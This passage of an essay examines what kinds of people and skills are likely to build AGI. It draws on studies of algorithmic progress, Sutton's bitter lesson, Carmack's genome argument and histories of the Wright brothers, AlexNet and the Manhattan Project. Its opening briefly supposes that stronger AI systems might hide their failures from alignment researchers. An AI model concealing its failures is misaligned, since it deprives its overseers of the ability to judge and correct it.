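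Their disagreement about experiments matters more for the question of skills. If weaker systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones, alignment researchers can learn from experiments, and people who are good at designing experiments and finding faults should be good at alignment. If stronger systems fail in new ways, or hide their failures, success with weaker ones could make researchers wrongly confident in a method, and they would need another way to know whether it works. Yudkowsky wanted a precise theory for that purpose in 2008, and nobody has produced one.

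## The argument that AGI is hard computer science

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser feared that a crowd of engineers might build an AGI by accumulating tricks. People who hold the same-skill view also expect AGI to come from large teams with a lot of computing power, but they are usually more optimistic about it. Some base their argument on how science progresses, and others on which AI methods have succeeded. Brockman cites the daily work of building large models, and the programmer John Carmack cites how little information the human genome holds.

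### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Hallquist's doubts about small groups, in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, partly answered a claim in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of scientists had grown enormously, yet the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suggested that discoveries have to come in sequence and that new ideas sometimes have to wait for an older generation to die, processes that hiring more people does not speed up.

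Hallquist agreed that twice as many researchers rarely solve a problem twice as fast. But he preferred a simpler explanation, that problems get harder as a field advances, so each step takes more people than the last. Yudkowsky thought this might be true of the chip maker Intel but that Intel was unusual, while Hallquist thought it was typical.

He also thought people are biased towards lone geniuses. Fiction often gives a team one clever character who invents everything, and in prehistory one person often could make a major advance. As evidence that large groups now do more of the work, he pointed out that Nobel Prizes are increasingly shared by two or three people and that scientific papers with one author have almost disappeared.

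This is good evidence that modern science needs many people, but weaker evidence about which skills they need. The Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had predicted the particle decades earlier, not to the many experimenters who found it. Hallquist treats this as unfair to the experimenters. But someone who believes that lone geniuses drive science could cite the same case, because without the prediction nobody would have known what to look for.

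Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a slightly different question in their 2011 debate. According to Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's own account, the motion was that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson opposed it. Yudkowsky said Hanson's position depends on intelligence having many small parts that different groups develop in different places, so that nobody gets far ahead. He answered that the brain looks more like a few major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred little ones.

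In the informal *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky first says there are 1,000 deep mathematical insights behind the brain, then says that people probably need about ten more, "definitely not one, not a thousand". One of the figures may be a transcription error. Even a need for ten would not settle his argument with Hanson, because ten laboratories could each contribute one insight.

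Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on AI scientists had already argued about how much a genius is worth. The reader who expected AGI to grow out of services such as Google search thought that most benefits of innovation come from gradual improvement. He said that fifty people just able to earn a master's degree in chemistry were far more valuable for that work than one person as clever as Yudkowsky. Someone replied that it would not be surprising if the best mathematicians or programmers were fifty times as productive as the weakest at inventing new algorithms.

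According to the reply, four geniuses with 200 passable assistants might well do better than six geniuses alone, but it doesn't follow that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than those four and their assistants. Neither side's argument depended on a different kind of thinking, though. A fifty-fold gap between programmers is a difference in level of skill, and a laboratory can respond to it by recruiting better programmers.

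### Where the gains came from

Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from large ideas and how much from small ones. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the computation each needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced it by a factor of less than two. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate factors predicted a total gain of 21.7, while the actual gain was 7.9.

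That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues think much of it came from two changes that help more as models get bigger. One was replacing the LSTM, a network design that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was a correction to how developers divide a computing budget between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised putting most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model.

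The first change saves a larger factor of computation as scale increases. Suppose the old design's error, above some minimum that no model can beat, falls with computation C as A·C^(−a), and the new design's falls as B·C^(−b), with b larger than a. The new design matches the old one's error at C with a smaller amount of computation C′, where B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a). The saving is therefore C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b), which grows with C because a/b is less than one, even if nobody invents anything further. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one.

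Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, which was on trend for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest training runs. At that scale, the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352, the corrected recipe by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares should be measured on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the Transformer and the corrected recipe together account for 88%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how researchers could have missed this. If they kept comparing larger and larger Transformers with an old LSTM, they would see efficiency rise every year and could mistake the growing benefit of one invention for a series of new ones.

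These figures fit Yudkowsky's few insights better than Hallquist's many contributors. But the insights came from machine learning researchers at large companies, and the DeepMind team found its correction by running a very expensive experiment. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an idea that matters enormously at large scale may look modest or even harmful at small scale. A brilliant person with one computer could have such an idea and reasonably discard it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a few deep thinkers will overtake the big laboratories, unless the idea they are looking for also works well on small machines, as Byrnes expects.

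Ho objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study extrapolates from LSTM experiments using fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations to conclusions about scales as large as 10^23. The study also covered no methods after 2023 and did no experiments on training data. Ho now thinks his earlier work misleadingly treated efficiency gains as a steady flow of new algorithms, and that better data explains much of the rest. Millidge had already argued for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), mostly from experience.

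Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by taking a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and training small models on the combinations. Going from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computation, compared with 3.7 times for the model recipes. Much of the improvement came from filtering web pages, for example by training a program to predict which pages would make a model better. Patel and Han warn that large models may be less sensitive to the quality of their training text. Still, improving data is the kind of patient, cumulative work that Hallquist had in mind, and studies that ignore those improvements will underrate it.

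Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gave more of the credit to computing power. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If y is the share of questions a model gets right, their equation is:

ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + β·log(computation) + release period + developer + remainder

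The release period captures improvements that all developers share, the developer term captures what one company does better than the rest, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Multiplying computation by ten raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so the odds rose about 2.2 times. Over the whole period, shared improvements had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much computation, while the computation behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Computing power therefore accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

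The other 10–20% doesn't include everything that ideas contributed. The Transformer came out five years before the first model in the sample, and an invention that nearly every developer already uses can't explain why one model beats another, however much it contributed to all of them. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in skill below the frontier, where some developers of smaller models got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others did. Even within a single company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. These differences suggest that a company has to do more than buy chips.

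In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes, the physicist who expects a small group to build AGI, estimated why it has become cheaper to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. By early 2026, anyone could train a model of similar ability, called nanochat, for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software tuned to the hardware by 2.5 and better data by 8. He says he has never trained a language model, and the split is only his estimate, but it usefully shows how gains from several kinds of work multiply. If he is right, no single factor accounts for half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

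### General methods and more computing power

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that rely on what people know about the subject. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess.

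Sutton tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, building in human knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress levels off. Then somebody gets ahead with search or learning on a bigger computer. He recommends giving a machine the ability to make discoveries instead of building in the ones people have already made.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the winning methods also contain plenty of human design. The networks that transformed computer vision, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, which people chose because they understood something about seeing. Brooks has a point, but that assumption is far more general than a rule about what a cat looks like, and Sutton's argument depends only on general design beating specific design.

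"The Bitter Lesson" is popular with engineers who want to build bigger systems, but it mainly devalues the knowledge of subject experts, such as chess masters and linguists, and the work of researchers who write that knowledge into programs. Somebody still has to invent the general methods. Sutton's own career is a poor argument for ignoring everything outside computing, since his first degree was in psychology and reinforcement learning owes a good deal to theories of how animals learn. The essay doesn't refute Deutsch either, because he wants to know how people create knowledge in general, not to program in the knowledge they have created. It counts against him only if researchers can find good general methods by experiment, without the philosophy.

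Sutton also has doubts about language models, the systems people most often cite in support of his essay. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate what people say, have no goals of their own, and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. Because they depend on a huge amount of human writing, he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

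The AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 were trained first by imitation, which Sutton dislikes, and then by reinforcement learning, which he helped to invent, so they don't clearly support either side. The results suggest that imitation was at least a useful place to start, but they don't resolve his complaint that models, unlike animals, don't keep learning during ordinary use. Sutton's remaining disagreement with the laboratories is about which general method to scale, and he expects people in his own field to settle it.

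### Great engineers and great researchers

If computing power matters this much, the people who can put it to use should matter too, as Brockman argued in *It's time to become an ML engineer* (2022). Building a large model means coordinating many computers, writing software that is very fast in some places and flexible in others, and letting a small team run a huge system. Brockman wrote that AI research consists of making and studying software, so great engineers can contribute "at the same level as great researchers". He said engineers with no machine learning background could be useful to OpenAI from their first day.

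Brockman was recruiting when he wrote this, and the post ends with his email address. But he had also watched engineers do the work. When asked in 2025 whether the claim still held, he answered "if not even more true", according to AI Engineer's transcript (2025). His main example was AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin and started the current AI boom. Alex Krizhevsky had written very fast code to run such networks on graphics chips. People in his laboratory felt sorry for him because he was using it on images that nobody cared about. His colleague Ilya Sutskever saw that they should apply it to ImageNet, a much bigger and harder collection.

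The example is better evidence that researchers and engineers are partners than that they are equals. Krizhevsky wrote the code that made the experiment possible, but its importance came from Sutskever's judgment. Brockman says that without the idea "you're dead in the water", and that without the engineering the idea never becomes a working system. So a laboratory needs both, but it could still find one much harder to hire. When asking the question, the interviewer observed that engineers see researchers making millions of dollars and wonder how to contribute as much. Pay depends on fashion and bargaining as well as on value, but it suggests that employers found outstanding researchers scarcer than outstanding engineers.

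Brockman's account of early friction at OpenAI also suggests that the skills differ. An engineer expects to agree on how two parts of a program will communicate and then write each part however seems best. If something goes wrong, the program usually crashes or reports an error. A bug in a training system may instead make the model slightly worse without anyone knowing why, so a researcher feels responsible for understanding every line.

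On one project, the engineers wrote code and the researchers argued over all of it. Brockman got the project moving by bringing five ideas at a time and happily letting a researcher reject four. He tells new engineers to assume they are missing something until they understand why the system works as it does. Only about half of the engineers he had seen enter the field succeeded. That is far too few for the skills to be identical, though it is consistent with the skills transferring after retraining.

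Efficiency studies probably undercount this kind of engineering. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys many more chips and finds that the connections between them reduce the figure to 40%. Its engineers work hard to get it back to 60%. An outsider comparing the two years sees unchanged efficiency and much more computing power, and attributes all the progress to the chips. Patel and Han make a related point about research on model design, much of which went into keeping large training runs from breaking down. When Mertens and colleagues attribute most frontier performance to computation, they are therefore partly measuring the skill of the people who made the computation usable, though nobody has estimated how much that skill contributes.

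### Whether research has become the bottleneck again

Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks ideas have become more important again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He wants models to learn from much less data, as people do, and said he had ideas about how to do this but could not discuss them freely. His company had raised $3 billion from investors, so he had a commercial reason to think that a new idea could achieve more than a bigger data centre.

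Some readers took him to mean that scaling was finished. He then clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Research and scaling have gone on together throughout, rather than in separate ages. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described AI progress as "dominated by scale", with the computation used to train leading language models having grown fivefold a year since 2020. But developers had changed what they were scaling. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* traces 18 months of gains at OpenAI to further training of a single base model, GPT-4o, mostly by reinforcement learning with increasing computation. Somebody had to work out how to make that training succeed before anyone could profitably spend more on it. The corrected recipe for data and model size also dates from the supposed age of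 scaling.

The 2026 proofs are evidence against the view that existing methods were nearly exhausted. They don't refute Sutskever's narrower claim, partly because "something important" is so vague. The most testable version of that claim is about learning efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's low move counts on the ARC-AGI-3 games look like efficient learning, but Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Sutskever is comparing all of that training with everything a child learns from.

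Brockman, the best-known champion of engineers, had said something similar a few months before Sutskever. He told the 2025 conference that basic research was returning because developers had pushed computation and data far enough to expose the limits of their algorithms. Mertens and colleagues expect the same if growth in computing power slows. The research they all describe is inventing and testing learning methods, which is already part of computer science. If they are right, excellent systems engineers will become somewhat less valuable relative to excellent experimenters, and the same-skill view still holds as long as it doesn't treat the two as interchangeable.

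### What the size of the genome implies

Deutsch and Carmack both argue from biology that the missing part of AGI may be small. Deutsch suggests that a single idea is missing, partly because human DNA differs from a chimpanzee's in only a few places, yet he thinks chimpanzees can't create explanations.

Carmack, a game programmer who founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, gave his version of this argument in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. He said that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, of which perhaps 40 megabytes is for the brain. So he expects the program for an AGI to take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome web browser, and thinks one person could write it.

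The human genome is a string of about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky used the same figure in arguing against Hanson, along with estimates that at least 90% of the genome is junk and that chimpanzees share 95% of it. A line of code averages perhaps 40 characters, at one byte each.

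| Part of the genome | Megabytes | Equivalent lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 750 | 19 million |
| The 10% that isn't junk | 75 | 1.9 million |
| Instructions for the brain (Carmack's figure) | 40 | 1 million |
| The 5% that differs from a chimpanzee's | 37.5 | 940,000 |
| The part of that 5% that isn't junk | 3.75 | 94,000 |

Carmack's 40 megabytes therefore corresponds to about a million lines, about thirty times more than he expects to need. He says that DNA is "not tightly coded", and much of it may deal with growing and feeding cells, which a computer doesn't have to do. That could close the gap, but this is a guess. The last row fits his estimate better, especially since roughly half of the differences must have arisen on the chimpanzee side. But those 94,000 lines are changes to a working chimpanzee brain, and nobody has the program for that brain.

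The same row is awkward for Deutsch, because tens of thousands of lines could hold one new idea, hundreds, or hardly any. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that people have almost exactly the same brain areas as chimpanzees, though some are larger, and that a human brain is about four times the size. Growing more of the same tissue might take very few genetic changes. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees supports scaling, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion Deutsch draws from it.

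Biologists would add that DNA doesn't build a brain by itself. Readers of the debate transcript pointed out that it needs the machinery of a living cell to interpret it. A child then needs years of experience and other people's knowledge. Carmack accepts this last point, since he expects a small program to grow into something complicated, as he says today's systems do. He puts the core code of models such as GPT-3 at a few thousand lines. The finished GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 350 gigabytes, nearly 500 times as much as the human genome. So the main premise, that a short program can produce an intelligent system, is plausible.

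Short programs can be very hard to find. A 100-character program contains 800 bits, and there are 2^800 strings of that length, a number with 241 digits. Almost all of them do nothing useful, and typing faster doesn't help find the right one. The shortcut that made very deep networks practical took at most three lines, but researchers had trained neural networks for decades before anyone showed how much it helped. Conversely, gradient-based training finds hundreds of billions of good parameter values in a few months. One reader of the transcript made the same point by saying that a megabyte packed with 1,000 deep insights would be harder to understand than a vastly longer file that mostly lists parts and contains only ten insights.

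Carmack said that his games and rockets had a clear path to completion, but that AGI is "not a simple matter of engineering", and he thought about half a dozen insights were still missing. He works apart from the big laboratories because their researchers have similar training and tend to try the same things, so it seemed worth having someone start from a different place. He still thought that a team was more likely to succeed and that his own attempt would probably fail.

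The size of the program also doesn't show who is likely to find it. Deutsch concludes that the field needs a philosopher's theory of knowledge. Carmack thinks a very good systems engineer who has read the important papers has a reasonable chance, and Yudkowsky wanted a few exceptionally bright researchers with years of freedom. All three start from the same fact about DNA, but each chooses the kind of person based on what he already believed about the missing ideas.

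## What the history of invention and computing shows

Deutsch, Carmack and Yudkowsky are all guessing what sort of person will solve a problem that nobody has solved. For older inventions, we know who succeeded, and we can also find people with similar abilities who tried and failed. We need to compare the two groups because an ability they shared can't explain why only some of them succeeded.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

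In 1900 a well-informed person would probably have expected Samuel Langley to build the first aeroplane. Langley, an astronomer, ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington and had invented an electric thermometer that could measure the heat in separate bands of sunlight. In 1896 two of his small, unmanned, steam-powered aircraft flew steadily over the Potomac River for 3,300 and 4,200 feet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*. Two years later the War Department gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a man, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*.

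Wilbur and Orville Wright made and repaired bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. They had no formal training in physics or engineering, as White (2025) notes in *What If Bicycles Held the Secret to Human Flight?*, but they could design and build light machinery and had been expert kite flyers as boys. They paid for their experiments themselves. They took up flight after the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and began by reading the main books on the subject, including Langley's. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Langley's reputation encouraged them to enter the field.

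The Wright brothers' most important decision was to work first on balance and steering, which they saw as the unsolved part of flight. In a 1901 speech included in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur divided the difficulties into wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought others had made good progress on the first two. Hiram Maxim, who invented the automatic machine gun, had built a steam-powered machine of about 8,000 pounds that lifted itself off its track, but nobody aboard could balance it. Wilbur calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. No one would let a cyclist ride through a crowded street after five hours of practice in ten-second bits. So the brothers wanted to practise by the hour, in gliders, before they added an engine.

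Most earlier designers had tried to make balance automatic, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V so that a tipping aircraft would right itself. The Wrights concluded that this worked in calm air but made an aircraft rock dangerously in wind, so they built one that the pilot had to balance, much as a cyclist balances a bicycle. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body, but a pilot can move only so much weight, while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The correcting force then also came from the wind and grew with the disturbance.

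Their 1901 glider could be steered, but it lifted far less than it should have. Designers of the time calculated lift in pounds as:

lift = k · S · V² · c

Here S is the wing area in square feet, V is the wind speed in miles per hour, and k is the pressure of a one-mile-per-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate facing it. Engineers had used 0.005 for k since the eighteenth century. c is the fraction of that pressure that a curved wing gets at a given angle, and Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for three degrees. With 308 square feet of wing and a 17-mile-per-hour wind, the formula gives 243 pounds of lift, almost exactly the combined weight of the glider and pilot. But such a wind would not lift even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds.

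Wilbur suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the standard value of k was at least 20% too large, and that Lilienthal's fraction was nearly 50% too large. Dividing 243 by 1.15², 1.2 and 1.5 gives 102 pounds, and Wilbur thought that stacking one wing above the other reduced the lift a little further. Historians now attribute more of the error to k and less to Lilienthal's table, which was fairly accurate for wings like his own. But the brothers were right to stop trusting the published figures.

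From September to December 1901, the Wright brothers made their own measurements of model wings in a small wind tunnel. According to NASA, they isolated the effect of each change by comparing pairs of wings that differed in one respect. They tabulated roughly 900 values, covering nearly 50 shapes at every angle from zero to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5. They found that a square plate got more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all earlier results. They nearly doubted their instruments, then built a weathervane as a separate check. It had two plates, each set to meet the wind at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight ahead. If their figures were right, a slight turn would put more pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round. The vane did turn further, and the plates settled at about 30 and 50 degrees, as the brothers expected.

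In the autumn of 1902 the Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, which confirmed that their lift tables were accurate and their controls worked. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb. So they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and argued about the theory for months, sometimes until each had adopted the other's position. The propellers they designed turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's.

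The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argues in *Flying bicycles* that the Wright brothers were unusually good at this sort of analogy and at finding counterexamples, and that no psychological theory or computer model when he wrote could explain how they did it. This gives some support to the distinct-thinking view. But mathematicians and programmers also spend much of their time looking for counterexamples, so the Wrights may have been better at a familiar skill.

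On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. The engine, which they and their mechanic Charles Taylor had got running in six weeks, gave about 12 horsepower. The machine still sometimes rolled over in turns whatever the pilot did, and the brothers did not fix this until September 1905.

Langley worked in the opposite order. His assistant Charles Manly, an engineer from Cornell, and the engine builder Stephen Balzer took five years to produce an engine that weighed 120 pounds and gave 52 horsepower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn’t Invent the Airplane* (1990) reports that Thomas Edison, after testing helicopter rotors, had concluded that flight needed an engine weighing no more than three or four pounds per horsepower. Manly's engine weighed 2.3 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights flew with a design that allowed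 for an engine of up to 200 pounds, or nearly 17 pounds per horsepower.

For the rest of the aircraft, Langley mostly scaled up his models. Doubling every length gives a machine four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. As children, the Wrights had run into this problem when their bigger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse than the original. Manly had no flying experience, and Invention & Technology describes controls so primitive that he was hardly more than a passenger. The aircraft fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. In another attempt on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded, its wings broke up and Manly nearly drowned. Langley blamed the launching gear for the October crash, but engineers who have since studied the design think the frame was too weak to fly.

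Langley struggled despite his scientific ability. He was known for precise measurements, yet the Wrights considered many of his conclusions about air pressure at small angles "little better than guesswork". Skill with machinery wasn't enough either. Maxim failed, and so did Alexander Graham Bell, who spent years on kites made of small pyramid-shaped cells. Octave Chanute, a distinguished builder of railway bridges who advised the Wrights, kept returning to wings that would adjust themselves.

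Augustus Herring may be the fairest comparison. He had studied engineering, worked for both Langley and Chanute, and glided more than almost any other American. In 1898 he briefly got a glider off the ground with a compressed-air motor, but he balanced it largely by shifting his body and made no further progress.

Supporters of the distinct-thinking view can argue that the Wrights won because they saw the problem differently, while supporters of the same-skill view can reply that they then solved it by building and measuring. The brothers didn't wait for a complete theory, and they didn't use the modern theory of lift that mathematicians in Germany and Russia were developing in the same years. They worked out a theory only for the propeller, because they didn't have the means to test enough propellers to find a good one.

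### AlexNet

The image-recognition network that Brockman uses as an example of great engineering also depended on a commitment to neural networks that began decades earlier. As Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, AI researchers had mostly rejected neural networks by the early 1970s, and cognitive scientists in San Diego revived them in the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton, whose first degree was in experimental psychology, joined them after his doctorate. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that they could train networks with several layers by working backwards from the error, a method others had already found. Hinton moved to Toronto the next year and kept working on neural networks for 25 years, though other methods often did better.

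This partly supports Dreyfus's complaint about technical training, since psychologists did much of the work that sustained neural network research. But they did it by writing programs and doing calculus, and Williams was a computer scientist.

Neural networks lacked enough data as well as computing power. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li began collecting pictures of everything English has a noun for, against the advice of people who thought better algorithms mattered more. She and her students hired workers online to label the pictures. The result, ImageNet, has over 15 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. In 2010 Li started a yearly contest using part of it, with 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test picture, and its top-five error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

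Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's graduate students, had first used his fast graphics-chip code on a collection of much smaller pictures. Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, believed that networks would keep improving as they got more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended his code to run on two graphics cards and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He spent about a year adjusting and retraining it. The final design took five or six days to train, so at that speed the machine could have finished at most about seventy full runs in a year.

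Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their original paper with new remarks, give these results:

| System | Contest images | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 2010 | 28.2% |
| Best published method after that | 2010 | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 2010 | 17.0% |
| Runner-up in 2012 | 2012 | 26.2% |
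| AlexNet, one network | 2012 | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, seven networks averaged | 2012 | 15.3% |

A single network would have beaten the runner-up by eight percentage points, though people usually quote the last figure. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several design choices separately. Spreading a larger network over two cards cut the error by 1.2 points, balancing the strength of signals within the network cut it by another 1.2, and letting neighbouring regions of the picture overlap cut it by 0.3. Together these make up about a third of the eight points. Much of the rest presumably came from training a large network on a large collection at all, which Krizhevsky's code had made practical. A simpler rule for when an artificial neuron responds also helped, since it made a small test network learn six times faster.

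The rival teams were capable and had the same pictures. They knew more about computer vision than Krizhevsky did, and that may have hurt them. Most vision researchers thought a good system had to be carefully designed by somebody who understood the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, because a neural network offers no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues criticised such researchers, anticipating the argument of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson".

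A group in Switzerland had almost the same skills and wasn't held back by the same belief. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, a similar kind of network trained on graphics chips. Those contests used smaller collections of images, and Hsu writes that the victories did not change the field's direction. DanNet was a technical success, but its limited influence suggests that Krizhevsky's programming, even combined with a belief in neural networks, would not have had the same effect without ImageNet.

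Hinton's summary is that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and that he himself got the Nobel Prize. He leaves out Li, but in the reprint he and his former students credit her group with supplying "the essential missing ingredient". So two of the decisive contributions were judgments about what was worth doing. Sutskever and Li made them as computer science researchers, and both relied on other people's work to act on them.

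Hinton's conviction is harder to assess. He was right about neural networks in the 1980s, but computers were then far too slow and labelled pictures too scarce for anyone to prove it. If chips had improved more slowly, he might have retired with the same beliefs and abilities but been little known outside his field.

### Menlo Park and the Manhattan Project

Edison, who began as a telegraph operator, opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* reports that some of his admirers regard the laboratory as his main innovation. He employed machinists, a glassblower and a mathematician, Francis Upton, so that one group could take an idea from calculation to finished product.

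Several inventors were working on electric lamps, including Joseph Swan in England and Maxim, then chief engineer of a rival lighting company. Edison's group designed the lamp together with the wires that would supply it. A lamp that uses power P at voltage V draws a current of P/V, and wires with resistance r waste (P/V)²·r as heat. Doubling the voltage cuts the waste to a quarter, or allows wires with a quarter of the copper for the same waste. But the lamp must then have four times the resistance, because its resistance is V²/P. Copper was expensive, so the group looked for a thin filament with high resistance, while many rivals had used thick ones with low resistance. Upton's calculations and Edison's sense of what customers would pay both led to the high-resistance filament.

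The same approach did not work when Edison turned to flight in the 1880s. He measured the lift of various rotors with a platform scale, then built an engine that burned ticker tape treated to make it explosive. A whole roll went off, burning an assistant and singeing Edison's hair. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that he gave up partly because he saw no market for a flying machine. If so, the commercial judgment that had helped him with lighting contributed to his abandoning an invention that later became a major industry.

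The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best historical example for people who think AGI needs only known skills and enough money. More than 100,000 people worked on it. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, ran the project. He chose the theoretical physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had never managed anything large, to direct the laboratory that designed the bomb. Nobody knew which way of producing the explosive material would work, so Groves paid for several at the same time.

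Industrial engineers did more than carry out the physicists' instructions. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium. The physicists had specified about 1,500 fuel tubes for each reactor, but DuPont's engineers, wanting a margin for error, insisted on room for 504 more. Some of the physicists thought this wasteful. In September 1944 the first large reactor started up and then shut down within hours, because a gas produced by the reaction was absorbing the neutrons needed to sustain it. Loading the extra tubes solved the problem.

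Germany also had excellent physicists. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German reactor programme included Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum mechanics. His group never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. It had far less money and no equivalent of Groves. But management alone doesn't explain the difference, because the group also relied on a mistaken measurement that made graphite look unsuitable for reactors.

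By 1942 physicists broadly understood what an atomic bomb required, so the problem resembled Yudkowsky's example of building a star, which we know is difficult because we know what it takes. The Manhattan Project is a good guide to the skills needed to build AGI if researchers already know the important principles of AGI. Otherwise, it is a guide only to what happens after someone discovers those principles.

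### The founders of AI and Cyc

The first AI researchers came from several fields. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had doctorates in mathematics, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, was a psychologist. Herbert Simon had a doctorate in political science and taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology's business school when he helped write the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. Many historians consider it the first AI program.

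Simon had studied how officials make decisions. He argued that people can't compare every option, so they use rules of thumb and stop when they find something good enough. He applied this idea to logic with Allen Newell, who had studied physics, and the programmer Cliff Shaw, both of the RAND Corporation. They designed a program to prove theorems. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program worked backwards from the theorem and used rules of thumb to decide what to try. Before the computer version was ready, Simon had his family and some students act out parts of the program using cards. The program eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic.

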